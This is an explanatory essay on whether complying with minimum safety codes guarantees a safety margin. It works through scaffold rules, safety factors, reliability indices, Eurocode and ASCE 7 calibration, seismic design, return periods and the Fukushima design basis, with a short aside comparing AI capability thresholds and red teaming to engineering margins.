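# Whether compliance with minimum regulatory standards certifies a safety margin

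## What a minimum standard promises and what a safety margin is

A minimum standard is the least that a law, code or other binding rule requires before anyone may build, sell or use a system. A safety margin is the amount by which the load a system can bear exceeds the load it has to bear. Whether compliance with a standard shows that a system has a safety margin depends on what the standard specifies, what it leaves open and which kind of failure is being considered. People often conclude that a bridge, an airliner or a reactor has strength to spare because it complies with its code, and this conclusion is sometimes sound.

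The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sets the legal minimum for scaffolds on American building sites. Every component must hold, without failing, its own weight plus at least four times the maximum intended load on it, a rule OSHA (2013) restated in a letter to a formwork company. If a scaffold passes inspection and the site manager wants to put an extra pallet of bricks on the top level the next day, the fourfold requirement seems to suggest that the scaffold will hold.

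Because the rule counts the scaffold's own weight only once, the guaranteed ratio of strength to total load is less than four. Suppose a bottom leg carries 5 kilonewtons (kN) of scaffold, roughly the weight of half a tonne, and another 5 kN of workers, tools and materials. The rule requires it to hold 5 + 4 × 5 = 25 kN. The total load is 10 kN, so the guaranteed ratio is 2.5. The same letter describes a rule for general industry that counted the scaffold's own weight as part of the intended load, a mismatch OSHA meant to remove. Under that rule, the leg would have to hold 4 × 10 = 40 kN.

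If the bricks double the intended load to 10 kN, the leg carries 15 kN, well under 25 kN, and should stand. Yet the scaffold no longer complies, since a leg with that intended load has to hold 45 kN. The manager wants to know how much load separates breaking the rule from collapse. She learns part of this from the inspector's pass, for loads that someone "reasonably anticipated", in the words of the federal definition.

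Building code writers promise no more than a minimum. The International Code Council's *Effective Use of the International Building Code* describes the model code behind most American building law as a set of minimum requirements, and Snohomish County's *Building Code* (2014) enacts nearly the same wording. *What Exactly is the Building Code?* (Kelley, 2013) explains that a model code has no legal force until a state or city adopts a particular edition. Iowa, for example, adopted the 2024 edition with amendments (Iowa Legislature, *General provisions*, 2025). Later editions may raise the loads or safety factors, so a claim that a building complies always refers to a particular edition.

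### One beam, three margins

Demand, written S, is whatever a system has to face: a load, an earthquake, an attack. Capacity, written R for resistance, is the most it can take before it fails. Failure is a broad word here. NASA's *Structural Design and Test Factors of Safety for Spaceflight Hardware* (2022) includes rupture, collapse, excessive deformation and anything else that leaves a structure unable to carry its specified loads or to work as designed. Each particular way of failing is a failure mode, and R has its own value for each. Two formulas then compare capacity with demand:

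- safety factor = R / S
- safety margin = R − S

The required safety factor is the value set by a code, while the realised safety factor is the value a given system has.

A beam that must carry 100 kN under a code with a required factor of 1.5 has to be strong enough for 150 kN. If engineers load the beam until it breaks at 180 kN, its realised factor is 1.8 and it complies. Its margin could correctly be given as the 50 kN the code requires above the load, the 30 kN of strength beyond the code's requirement, or the full 80 kN of strength beyond the load.

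| Counted from | Counted to | Margin | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| load (100 kN) | required strength (150 kN) | 50 kN | the reserve the code demands |
| load (100 kN) | real strength (180 kN) | 80 kN | the reserve this beam has |
| required strength (150 kN) | real strength (180 kN) | 30 kN | what the builder added beyond the code |

Only the 80 kN is a safety margin in the strict sense of R − S, but professionals use the other two every day. NASA calculates a margin by dividing the allowable load by the product of the expected load and the required factor, then subtracting one. For the beam, that gives 180 / (100 × 1.5) − 1 = 0.2, which is the 30 kN as a share of the required 150 kN. A beam that broke at exactly 150 kN would have a margin of zero and still pass, even though it could carry 50% more than its expected load.

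Nuclear engineers have a similar habit for a different reason. *Safety margins of operating reactors* (2003), from the UN's nuclear agency, the IAEA, first defines the margin strictly as the distance between a parameter's actual value and the value at which a component fails. Often neither value is known precisely, so in practice engineers measure the distance between the value a computer model predicts and the regulator's acceptance criterion. One such criterion is 1200°C for the metal cladding around the fuel. A plant whose calculated cladding temperature reaches 1200°C has no margin by this measure, though its fuel rods may still keep a shape that water can cool.

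The certificate alone establishes only the 50 kN reserve, because compliance means that R is at least 150 kN. The figure of 180 kN came from a test to destruction, which few owners will pay for because it destroys the beam. The 50 kN also depends on the load estimate. If traffic actually puts 130 kN on the beam, the guaranteed reserve falls to 20 kN, even though the beam is unchanged.

These figures all concern collapse under a single load. If the beam starts to bend permanently at 140 kN, its margin against yielding is 40 kN, half its margin against collapse. Repeated loading adds the risk of fatigue, in which damage builds up with each cycle and a part can crack under a load it has carried many times before. Kitplanes' *Stressing Structure*, written for amateur builders, explains that in aircraft work each margin applies to one load condition at one location on a part. A structure therefore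 has many margins, and a large one does not compensate for a small one.

### Three things the claim can mean

"Compliance certifies a margin" can be a claim about the rule, about compliant systems in general, or about one system facing an event the rule doesn't cover. Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the others.

As a claim about the rule, the statement that compliance certifies a safety margin means that the rule has a margin built in. Anyone can check this by reading what factor the rule sets and how it defines the load, then calculating how far its limit lies below the point of failure. The scaffold rule clearly has such a margin. In reactor analysis, the margin exists almost by definition. According to an OECD text, an "adequate safety margin" exists when a conservative prediction stays under the acceptance criterion, which the regulator sets low enough to make the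 probability of failure negligible. Modern building codes take longer to check because they split the factor into several partial factors and calibrate these to a reliability index (β), the distance between average capacity and average demand in standard deviations of their difference.

A margin of this kind depends on conditions. NASA presents its factors as minimum values but allows lower ones where a risk assessment justifies them, and its standard does not cover how design loads are determined. If the load estimate is too low, the factor multiplies a number that is too small. *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, by Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, three engineers with long NASA careers, says the usual aircraft factor of 1.5 is meant to cover accidental loads above the design limit, the extra bending that such loads cause, and parts that are thinner than the analysis assumed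 but within tolerance. The paper's list of what the factor does not cover is longer, and includes errors in the structural analysis, poor design, and manufacturing faults such as misdrilled holes. The three engineers consider it luck when the factor saves a badly made part.

The claim that most compliant systems are stronger than the rule requires is statistical, and there are decent reasons to expect it to be true. A code sets a minimum, and Kelley notes that a designer may specify 2 × 8 lumber where the code calls for 2 × 6. Timber and steel also come in standard sizes, so a designer who needs slightly more than one size provides buys the next size up.

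Other pressures reduce margins. The IAEA describes how better computer models can reveal unused margin in a reactor, which the owner may then use to raise power output with no change to the acceptance criteria. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Safety Margins Action Plan* (2007) grew out of concern that power increases, longer plant lives and heavier use of fuel can erode the original margins while the plant still meets every requirement. Several changes together can reduce margins by more than the sum of their separate effects. Even if compliant plants have a generous margin on average in one decade, they may not have it in the next.

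To settle the statistical claim, researchers would have to measure the strength of a representative sample of compliant systems, or keep records of overloads that include both survivals and losses. Zipay and colleagues instead list seven airliners that broke up in flight, including a Boeing 707 that met a gust far above its design limit in 1966. They also list three that survived loads beyond their limits, including a Boeing 727 that lost about 34,000 feet in 63 seconds in 1979 and landed with all 89 people alive. These survivals show that certified aircraft can have spare strength and that it can save lives. They do not establish a survival rate, because the list is incomplete and does not include the number of aircraft that exceeded their limits without incident.

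The strongest claim is that this particular system has a margin against events the rule leaves out. Supporting it requires evidence of how strong the system is, both as built and as it stands today, in the failure mode the event would trigger, and of how severe the event could be. Compliance provides neither. The beam's 80 kN will help if an unusually heavy truck crosses it, because the truck tests the same failure mode as the code did, but it can't be used to predict how long the beam would last in a fire. In nuclear regulation, the events a plant must by rule withstand are called its design basis. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency points out that safety margins are defined only for the specific scenarios analyzed, which makes it hard to infer the safety of the whole plant from them.

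Much confusion comes from showing that something meets a rule and then relying on it to withstand an event the rule leaves out. The site manager with her bricks makes this mistake if she takes "four times" to mean that the scaffold is tough in general. The factor doesn't account for a truck backing into one of the legs.

### Rules that fix a capacity and rules that fix a procedure

Every rule discussed so far has included a number that bears on strength, but many safety rules have no such number. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sort rules by the stage of a firm's work at which the regulator steps in. A performance rule specifies the result and leaves the method to the firm. A prescriptive rule specifies the technology or the steps. A process rule, which they call management-based, requires the firm to plan, which includes identifying its hazards, choosing its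 controls, keeping records and correcting what goes wrong.

American scaffold law uses all three kinds of rule, as OSHA's *Scaffolding eTool* shows. The four-times requirement is a performance rule. The one-inch limit on the gap between platform and uprights and the required strength grade for lumber are prescriptive rules. The duty to train workers and have a competent person inspect suspension ropes before each shift is a process rule. Performance and prescriptive rules can differ very little. The Mercatus Center quotes an American court as saying that requiring that a driver can see in the dark is not very different from requiring that the car have lights.

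For safety margins, the distinction that matters is between process rules and other rules. A performance rule can set a capacity directly. A prescriptive rule can do so indirectly, since an engineer can calculate strength from the material and dimensions, although some prescriptive rules, such as one about gaps in a platform, set no strength at all. The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018) illustrates the distinction with pipelines. US regulators set a formula for the highest safe operating pressure and let the operator choose the steel and wall thickness, so a compliant pipeline has a known relation between strength and pressure. For damage from digging, where the danger varies from field to suburb, they require each operator to write its own damage-prevention programme, so compliance establishes only that the operator has a programme.

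Process rules can still be very valuable, because some risks arise from conditions particular to one site, which the regulator cannot know in advance. Coglianese (2017), in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, warns that performance rules work badly where nobody can adequately define, measure or monitor the performance. But the National Academies state explicitly that rules requiring management systems do not oblige firms to achieve any specified outcome. Coglianese and Lazer describe how American food-safety law, for example, requires a meat processor to find the points in production where contamination can be controlled and choose its own limit for each. Two plants can therefore comply equally well even if one sets its limits much closer than the other to the level at which people fall ill. An outsider has to read a plant's plan to find what margin, if any, it has.

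Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, raise the same question, but less about them can be measured. Developers and some rules set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards, for example because it could help a novice make a weapon. Safeguards include training the model to refuse dangerous requests and filtering its answers. In adversarial testing, also called red teaming, people or programs try to break these safeguards. A safeguard has a margin like the beam's, where attackers supply the demand and the capacity is the hardest attack the safeguard withstands. A capability threshold is more like the 1200°C limit on fuel cladding, and the margin is how far below it the model stays.

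AI law so far tends to regulate how firms manage risk rather than how their systems perform. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, favour this approach and see it as central to the European Union's AI Act, which requires makers of high-risk systems to follow a "continuous iterative process" of risk management. The EU's Code of Practice adds detail for developers of general-purpose models. Coglianese and Crum class red teaming as a management practice that a regulator might also require. A firm can fully comply with such a requirement and find that its safeguards are weak. They doubt that uniform performance tests could solve this problem for general-purpose models, because the models' uses are too varied and their harmful outputs are too numerous and too hard to define. They note that an AI-assisted car brake is easier to test because regulators can use the same test as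 for any other brake.

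## Finding the safety factor inside an engineering code

A modern building code divides its safety factor among its load factors, its strength factors and its definitions of "load" and "strength". Anyone who wants to know how much reserve a compliant beam has must combine all three.

### From one factor to several

Until the 1960s, American engineers worked with allowable stresses. They calculated the stress in each member under its expected loads and kept it below a fixed fraction of the stress at which the material would yield or break. As a formula:

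Rₙ / FS ≥ ΣQ

Rₙ is the nominal strength, which the engineer calculates from the code's formulas and the specified material. Each Q is the effect of one kind of load, such as snow, and FS is the safety factor. If the code limits stress to 60% of the yield stress, FS is 5/3. NIST's *Probability-Based Load Criteria for Structural Design*, a history by the engineer Bruce Ellingwood, gives this example and adds that no one knew the accompanying risk of failure. The people who wrote the standard chose 5/3 as a value judgement based on past experience.

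Using the same safety factor for every load makes some structures safer than others. In 1980, the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) gave the example of two concrete roofs designed for the same snow load, one a heavy slab on beams and the other a thin folded plate. Engineers can predict the weight of concrete more closely than the weight of snow. Most of the heavy roof's load is concrete, so that roof is less likely to fail than the light one, although both meet the same allowable stresses.

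A single safety factor is more dangerous when one load counteracts another. In the Bureau's example, a tall structure's weight compresses its base with a stress of 400 pounds per square inch (psi) while the wind pulls up one side with 500 psi, leaving a net pull of 100 psi. If the material can take 200 psi in tension, the safety factor appears to be 2. But if the wind's effect grows by only 20%, to 600 psi, the net pull reaches 200 psi and the material cracks. The Bureau's report mentions this as the reported cause of the collapse of the Ferrybridge cooling towers in England.

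Load and resistance factor design deals with both problems by giving each source of uncertainty its own factor:

φRₙ ≥ ΣγᵢQᵢ

The resistance factor φ is below 1 and reduces the calculated strength. The load factors γ are mostly above 1 and increase the loads. *Load and Resistance Factor Design* (Galambos, 1981) set out the version for steel, with a φ of 0.85 for beams and 0.75 for columns because beam theory is more accurate. For an ordinary floor, the factored load is 1.2D + 1.6L, where D is the dead load (the weight of the structure and everything fixed to it) and L is the live load of people and furniture. The live load has the larger factor because it is harder to predict.

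The beam in the previous section carried 100 kN under a flat factor of 1.5. Under the new formula, the strength it needs depends on what makes up the 100 kN.

| Dead load | Live load | 1.2D + 1.6L | Nominal strength needed (φ = 0.85) | Overall factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 kN | 20 kN | 128 kN | 151 kN | 1.51 |
| 40 kN | 60 kN | 144 kN | 169 kN | 1.69 |
| 20 kN | 80 kN | 152 kN | 179 kN | 1.79 |

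The safety factors in the last column don't appear in the code. An owner who wants one has to divide the nominal strength by the unfactored load, and the result for one beam won't apply to the next.

Galambos sized a steel floor beam this way. The beam runs over two 28-foot spans, with 32 feet between beams. The dead load is 57.5 pounds per square foot. The basic live load is 50 pounds per square foot, which the code reduces to 30 because the beam supports a large area. Each foot of beam must carry 1.2 × 57.5 × 32 + 1.6 × 30 × 32 = 3,744 pounds. A standard section that weighs 50 pounds per foot is just strong enough. The 1978 allowable-stress rules led him to a section that weighs 62 pounds per foot for the same floor, or 24% more steel.

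When a building's weight resists another load, such as wind that could overturn it, the code reduces the dead load in the calculation, because increasing it would make the structure look safer. Through its 1995 edition, ASCE 7, the main American standard for loads on buildings, required the overturning effect of wind to stay below two-thirds of the stabilising effect of the building's weight, which is a safety factor of 1.5. The 1998 edition dropped that requirement and added a check that counts only 60% of the weight. Jaspal Singh Saini, an engineer at Bechtel, points out in STRUCTURE magazine that neither the current ASCE 7 nor the 2024 International Building Code states a factor against overturning or sliding for new buildings, except for 1.5 on retaining walls. He argues that the reduced dead load already provides the margin, and that engineers who apply another factor of 1.5 waste material.

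He is right for wind at the everyday design level, since 1 / 0.6 is about 1.67. The matching check for earthquakes sets 60% of the weight against 70% of the earthquake load, so the factor against the full earthquake load is only 0.7 / 0.6, or about 1.17. A reader who searched the code for a stability factor would find none and could wrongly conclude that there was no margin, or assume the traditional 1.5 and overestimate the margin for earthquakes.

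Some code formulas are precise but have an unknown safety margin. Villaverde and Portillo (2004), in *Problems Associated with Current Overly Prescriptive Seismic Codes*, examine the ASCE 7 formula for the earthquake force on equipment fixed to a building. The formula assumes that peak acceleration rises in a straight line from the ground to three times the ground value at the roof. Accelerations recorded in three buildings differed significantly from that line, and Villaverde and Portillo conclude that the formula's safety margin is unknown.

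### From a factor to a probability

Neither demand nor capacity is really a single number. Two beams from the same mill differ in strength, and nobody knows in advance the heaviest load a floor will carry in 50 years. Let μR and μS stand for average capacity and average demand, and σR and σS for their standard deviations, which measure how widely each one varies. The margin R − S then has an average of μR − μS. If capacity and demand vary independently, its standard deviation is √(σR² + σS²). Dividing the average by the standard deviation gives the reliability index from the previous section:

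β = (μR − μS) / √(σR² + σS²)

If R and S both follow normal distributions (bell curves), the probability of failure is Φ(−β), the share of the standard normal distribution that lies below −β.

Suppose two members each carry an average load of 1. The first has an average capacity of 1.5, so its safety factor is 1.5. The standard deviation is 0.075 (5%) for its capacity and 0.1 (10%) for its load. The standard deviation of the difference between them is √(0.075² + 0.1²) = 0.125, so β = 0.5 / 0.125 = 4. The probability of failure is about 3 in 100,000.

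The second member has a safety factor of 2, but its capacity has a standard deviation of 20% (0.4) and its load has one of 30% (0.3). The combined standard deviation is 0.5, so β = 1 / 0.5 = 2, and the probability of failure is about 2 in 100. This member is roughly 700 times more likely to fail than the first despite its larger safety factor, so a buyer who compared only safety factors would choose the wrong one.

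The factors in this comparison are ratios of averages, whereas codes usually start from a deliberately low strength. In the Eurocodes, the European standards for structural design, the factor on the yield strength of steel is 1.0, which adds no margin of its own. *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes* (Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen, 2023) takes the strength an engineer starts from as 83% of the average, so the average piece of steel still has a reserve of about 1.2. Timber has a factor of 1.3 on a strength that is 71% of the average, which gives a reserve of about 1.8. Timber needs the larger reserve because its strength varies by 20%, compared with 5% for steel.

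Galambos used a logarithmic version of β to compare his floor beams, and got 5.6 for the heavier one and 3.5 for the lighter. He took the average strength to be 1.17 times the nominal strength, but his own data give 1.11, which lowers the indices to about 5.3 and 3.2. If the normal curve applied, a β of 5.6 would mean about one failure in 100 million, which no record of real beams could confirm. Galambos preferred to report β instead of a probability because nobody knew the distributions precisely, and he used it to compare designs.

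Code committees now set targets for β. Formichi (2025) gives 3.8 as the central value in EN 1990, the Eurocode that sets the basis for the others, in *EN 1990 ‘Eurocode*, a presentation he gave as chair of its committee. National authorities make the final choice. For ordinary buildings, ASCE 7-22 sets a target of 3.0 where failure would be ductile, meaning a member bends and stretches before it breaks. STRUCTURE magazine (2022) equates this to about one failure in 30,000 years.

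| Standard | What fails | Target β | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 1990, central value | a structural member | 3.8 over 50 years | about 7 in 100,000 over 50 years |
| ASCE 7-22, ordinary buildings, most loads | a structural member, in a ductile way | 3.0 | about 3 in 100,000 a year, or 1.5 in 1,000 over 50 years |
| ASCE 7-22, earthquakes | the building, by collapse | expressed as a probability | 1 in 100 over 50 years |

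The calculated probability of failure is about 20 times lower for a European beam than for an American one, but this ratio is not a reliable estimate for actual beams. The two committees used different statistics for loads and strengths, and a small change in those statistics can shift the reliability index β by several tenths.

A target also depends on how much extra safety costs. *Target Reliability*, by the Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), an international group of specialists, recommends a β of 4.2 for the most common case. For the same consequences of failure, it recommends 3.3 where extra safety is expensive and 4.4 where it is cheap.

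### Where the targets came from

The Americans who wrote the first set of load factors chose their target by looking at what engineers were already building, rather than by deciding what risk the public should bear. In the summer of 1979, Ellingwood brought Galambos, James MacGregor and Allin Cornell to the National Bureau of Standards. They collected statistics on loads and strengths and calculated β for steel, concrete, timber, masonry and aluminium members that complied with the codes of the day. The typical values were 3.0 for gravity loads such as furniture and snow, 2.5 when wind was included and 1.75 for earthquakes. They then searched for load factors that would reproduce these values more evenly and arrived at 1.2D + 1.6L.

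Engineers call this procedure calibration. As a result, a compliant building is, on average, about as safe as its predecessors. Amoroso, Jampole and Morgan (2022) conclude in *Tornado Effects on Buildings* that, for loads other than earthquakes, the risk of structural failure in buildings 30 or 40 years old should not differ much from that in new ones.

The four researchers kept the existing levels without claiming that they were right. Taken literally, a β of 1.75 means a failure probability of about 4 in 100, compared with about 1 in 1,000 for a β of 3.0. They left the profession to debate four options: show that its simple wind and earthquake calculations overstated the danger, show that gravity loads had more safety than necessary, explain why a lower level was appropriate for wind and earthquakes, or raise that lower level. The load factors entered the standard in 1982 and had hardly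 changed when Ellingwood wrote his history about two decades later.

The best argument for calibration is that ordinary buildings rarely fail, so average practice in 1979 was probably safe enough for the kinds of building that existed then. Ellingwood himself limits the argument to technology that is stable or changes slowly. A new material or an unusually light structure has no record of rare failure, and a β carried over from older buildings is weak evidence of its safety.

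European engineers recently declined a chance to move away from past practice. The Eurocodes apply a factor of 1.35 to permanent loads and 1.5 to all variable ones. Formichi reports that an optimisation for the new edition gave 1.20 for permanent loads, 1.60 for people and furniture, 1.94 for wind and 2.35 for snow. He cites Vrouwenvelder, Dimova and colleagues, who argue in *Reliability background of the Eurocodes* for caution about such a jump because the theory was open to question, the record showed no urgent need, and the economic consequences could be large. *A consistent approach to the calibration of partial factors* (Formichi, Landi and Croce, 2025) describes the discussion of targets and factors as still under way.

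Using one factor for all variable loads makes some compliant designs much safer than others. Köhler and colleagues calculated the reliability index β for 810 design cases that followed the Eurocodes exactly. Under the most demanding of the three formulas a country may choose from, the average was 3.74, close to the target of 3.8, but individual cases ranged from 2.4 to 4.5. Under a normal distribution, those extremes correspond to failure probabilities of about 8 in 1,000 and 3 in a million, so one fully compliant member can be over 2,000 times more likely to fail than another. Separate factors for wind, snow and furniture would roughly halve the spread in β.

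*Lifetime and annual structural reliability implicitly required by the Eurocodes* finds average reliability that generally exceeds the target, but it also finds a large scatter, with some designs falling short. Whether the average lands just above or just below the target depends on the assumptions about loads, so disagreement on that point matters little. The scatter is the more robust result, as Köhler and colleagues themselves say. They also note that about 20 years of use have produced no evidence of higher failure rates in countries that chose the less demanding formulas. This may be partly because these reliability indices describe single members. A whole structure is normally more reliable than one of its members, according to Markova, Sousa and colleagues in *Reliability of structural members designed with the Eurocodes NDPs*.

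### What the computed probability leaves out

Engineers had reasons for safety factors long before they could calculate β. In *Safe Design* (2006), Hansson, a philosopher of technology, lists five reasons from standard accounts of structural mechanics. A safety factor should compensate for higher loads than foreseen, worse material than foreseen, an imperfect theory of how the structure fails, possible unknown failure mechanisms, and human error, for example in design. He holds that only the first two fit naturally into a probability calculation.

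| Source of failure | Does β include it? |
|---|---|
| Higher loads than foreseen | Yes, through the variation in S |
| Worse material than foreseen | Yes, through the variation in R |
| Imperfect theory of the failure | Partly, where tests show how far predictions miss |
| Unknown failure mechanisms | No |
| Human error | No |

The third row departs a little from Hansson, who counts errors of theory among the things that are hard to express as probabilities. Galambos used 41 tests of continuous steel beams, in which the measured strength averaged 1.06 times the prediction and varied by 7%, and included that variation in calculating β. This works for a known mechanism that someone has tested, but it can't account for errors in the theory outside what the tests covered.

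Even the first two rows are weaker than they look, because tests on a material show where most results lie but rarely include enough extreme values to show the shape of the curve far from the average, where failures happen. For the two members above, the normal curve gave failure probabilities of 3 in 100,000 and 2 in 100. Engineers use the lognormal distribution, a slightly lopsided curve, just as often. If capacity and load follow it instead, with the same averages and standard deviations, the first probability rises fourfold to 12 in 100,000, while the second stays at about 2 in 100. The choice of curve matters most for the safest structures, which are the kind codes are meant to produce.

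EN 1990 deliberately makes no allowance for gross human errors, as Formichi notes, and recommends separate checks on design and construction to prevent them. JCSS also leaves them out when it sets its targets. A safety factor can still help, since extra strength works regardless of why it is needed. Suppose a design error leaves the first member 20% weaker than intended. Its average capacity falls from 1.5 to 1.2, and it will probably stand. But β drops from 4 to about 1.7, and the probability of failure rises to about 4 in 100. If one such member in 1,000 had this error, the error would add about 4 failures per 100,000 members, more than all the causes in the original calculation combined.

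Calibration partly makes up for the formula's omission of human error. The older buildings performed well despite human errors, so the new factors calibrated to them include the reserve that absorbed those errors, although no term in the formula represents it. Nobody knows how large this reserve is, and a designer who uses β to trim "excess" strength from a structure may be removing it.

Engineers have argued for decades about whether probability should replace the safety factor altogether. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* argues that it should. Load and resistance both vary, so their ratio does too, and a single value of the factor has no engineering meaning beyond locating the middle of a distribution. The paper therefore treats the probability of failure as the only rational measure. The comparison of factors 1.5 and 2 shows how strong this argument is when the distributions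 are known. *Safety Factors and Probability in Structural Design* (1969) took a middle position, combining an allowable risk with an "uncertainty factor" for incomplete knowledge.

Hansson objects that a calculation can't account for the possibility that it is wrong. He imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. The analysis shows that lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars per life they could be expected to save, and that the money would save far more people elsewhere. Hansson thinks a good engineer should install the lifeboats anyway, because the analysis may contain a mistake that would lead to disaster.

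His example supports lifeboats better than it supports safety factors. Lifeboats help no matter what sinks the ship, while a thicker hull helps only against the kinds of damage it can resist. In structures, the closest thing to a lifeboat is robustness, the ability to undergo an unforeseen event without disproportionate damage. EN 1990 now explicitly requires robustness, though according to a note, most structures designed to the Eurocodes are assumed to have enough without further measures.

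Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, conclude that engineers need both probabilistic analysis and safety factors. Probabilistic analysis is good for setting priorities and judging the effect of a safety measure, but in most applications it can't provide an objective probability of failure. Safety factors deal with dangers that have no meaningful probability. Vrouwenvelder (2014), in *Reliability based structural design*, is more hopeful that probabilistic theory can in principle handle every kind of uncertainty, but observes that practice still adds robustness and quality assurance. Judging by the Eurocodes, Doorn and Hansson describe current practice well, since committees use probabilities to set the safety factors and engineers then design with those factors.

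### Why earthquakes are an exception

A compliant building should suffer no structural failure under wind and snow, but it may be wrecked in a severe earthquake and still have met the code's aims. Ghosh, in *Is Seismic Design by U.S. Codes and Standards Deficient?*, repeats the aims that Californian engineers had set down by 1996. A building should come through minor shaking undamaged and moderate shaking with no structural damage. In the strongest shaking recorded or forecast for its site, it should not collapse, but it may have structural damage that is in some cases too expensive to repair.

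ASCE 7 limits the probability that a building will totally or partially collapse in the maximum considered earthquake, a very severe level of shaking with a long return period, defined for each site. According to the software company ideCAD's summary of the standard and the federal guidance behind it, the limit is 10% for ordinary buildings, 6% for the next category up and 2.5% for the most important, such as hospitals. For most American sites, the hazard maps use a level of shaking adjusted to give a standard building a 1% chance of collapse in 50 years from all earthquakes combined.

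Amoroso and colleagues calculate that the risk of collapse in an earthquake is about 2 in 10,000 a year. That is roughly seven times the target for the failure of a single member in an ordinary building under other loads, such as snow. The gap in collapse risk is even wider, because a building can lose a member without collapsing. An owner who knows that a building "meets code" may therefore have strong assurance against snow but much weaker assurance against earthquakes.

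Buildings have often done better than these figures suggest. Housner and Jennings (1977), in *Earthquake Design Criteria for Structures*, studied multi-storey concrete buildings that went through the 1971 San Fernando earthquake near Los Angeles. On average, such buildings could resist two to three times the horizontal force in the code without severe structural damage. Housner and Jennings estimated that the buildings could have taken five times the code force or more without collapsing, though the earthquake did not test this. They still describe the overall margin in building codes as unknown, because code writers set it by judgement and never calculated it item by item.

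For large projects such as dams and nuclear plants, they warned of the opposite problem. If a geologist, a seismologist, an earthquake engineer and a designer each apply a factor of 1.5 for caution, the combined factor is 1.5⁴, or about 5, and possibly nobody involved knows it.

People still disagree about whether ordinary buildings should be stronger, and much of the dispute is about cost. The US Geological Survey's HayWired study modelled a magnitude 7.0 earthquake on the Hayward Fault, which runs through the cities east of San Francisco Bay. Even if every building in the region met the current code, 0.4% could collapse, 5% could be unsafe to occupy and 19% could have restricted use. According to the study, stricter codes could let 95% of the region's people stay in their homes and workplaces, for a small percentage increase in cost.

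The seismologist Lucy Jones said in a television interview that 50% more strength against sideways forces would add 1% to the cost of construction. Ghosh, who sits on the committees for ASCE 7 and the American concrete standard, calls the basis for that figure "far from clear". He also argues that the figure covers too little, because a stronger frame does not protect the pipes, ceilings and equipment that a building needs to function. California's hospital regulator has had to make dozens of changes to the code in addition to raising the strength factor.

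His second point is the better one. Making a building usable the day after an earthquake takes more than adding 50% to its strength, so the full cost must be more than 1%. The objection is much weaker if the aim is fewer collapses, since collapse depends mainly on the structure. Ghosh agrees that improvement is desirable and points to Japan, which introduced a two-stage check in 1981. The first stage is meant to keep a building working after the moderate earthquakes it will probably experience several times, and the second is meant to keep people safe in a severe one. Buildings designed under that rule performed well in the 1995 Kobe earthquake, while damage was concentrated in older ones.

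## Checking which events the design basis covers

A safety factor multiplies an assumed load. If engineers expect waves of up to 4 metres and build a seawall with a factor of 1.5, the wall will hold back 6 metres of water, and whether that is enough depends on how they arrived at the 4 metres. For a nuclear plant, such assumptions make up the design basis. Building codes also rest on assumed loads, though they seldom call them a design basis.

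Regulators usually fix these assumptions in one of two ways. For earthquakes, floods and wind they choose a return period, and for accidents inside a plant they draw up a list. (Nuclear security has a counterpart, the design-basis threat, which describes the attackers a plant must be able to stop.)

### Return periods

The return period of an event is the average time between events at least as severe. If it is T years, the chance of such an event in any one year is 1/T, and the chance of at least one in n years is

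1 − (1 − 1/T)ⁿ

The formula assumes that the chance is the same every year and does not depend on what happened in earlier years. For a house just above the 100-year flood level, it gives about a 26% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰) of flooding during a typical 30-year mortgage.

A building that lasts 50 years has a 1 − (474/475)⁵⁰, or 10%, chance of experiencing at least one 475-year earthquake. Eurocode 8, the European standard for earthquake design, starts from that 10% chance in 50 years, and 475 years is the matching return period.

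| Return period | Chance of a worse event in 30 years | Chance in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 26% | 39% |
| 475 years | 6% | 10% |
| 1,000 years | 3% | 5% |
| 10,000 years | 0.3% | 0.5% |

A return period expresses a yearly probability, not a schedule. The chance of a 100-year flood is 1% this year even if one occurred last year, and there is a 37% chance that a century will pass without one. The 10% for the earthquake is the chance that the shaking will exceed the design level, not the chance that the building will collapse. Beyond that level, the building depends on whatever strength the code's factors have added.

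### Lists of accidents

For failures inside a reactor, regulators traditionally start from a list of design-basis accidents. The designers must assume that each accident on the list happens and show that the plant stays within the regulator's limits. In one classic case, the largest pipe carrying cooling water breaks completely, and the emergency cooling must keep the fuel cladding below a limit such as the 1200°C mentioned earlier. Nobody has to estimate how often pipes break, because the list is based on a judgement about which accidents are credible.

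The single-failure criterion requires designers to assume that, on top of the accident, any one component of the safety system also fails, for example a pump that doesn't start. The system must still do its job. Plants therefore have spare pumps, valves and generators. If each of two emergency generators fails to start one time in 100, and the failures are independent, both fail one time in 10,000.

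A spare generator adds much less protection if one cause can disable both. If one emergency in 1,000 also floods the room the generators share, the chance of losing both rises to about 11 in 10,000, almost all of it from the flood. A third generator in the same room would barely change that figure. A plant can meet the single-failure criterion and still have this weakness, because the criterion concerns faults in single components.

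The list of design-basis events can also be too short. Japan's regulator at the time, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), let plant operators leave out station blackout, the loss of all alternating-current power, on the grounds that it was unlikely and that plants had other protection. NISA also asked the operators to draft the justification for the omission. *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012), by a commission of the Japanese parliament (NAIIC), made these exchanges public.

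### Fukushima Daiichi

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) obtained its permits for the six reactors of Fukushima Daiichi, on Japan's Pacific coast, between 1966 and 1972. Japan then had no guideline for choosing a tsunami height. According to TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report*, the designers used the highest level on record, 3.122 metres, which a gauge at the port of Onahama in Fukushima Prefecture had measured after the Chilean earthquake of 1960.

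The natural ground was about 35 metres above the sea. TEPCO lowered it to 10 metres for Units 1 to 4 and 13 metres for Units 5 and 6, and put the seawater pumps even lower, on the shore. The American Nuclear Society notes that many people later asked why the authorities had allowed this excavation, which made access from the port easier.

| Date | Source of the figure | Tsunami height |
|---|---|---|
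| 1966–1972 | highest level measured in the area | 3.1 m |
| 2002–2009 | standard method of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers | 5.4–6.1 m |
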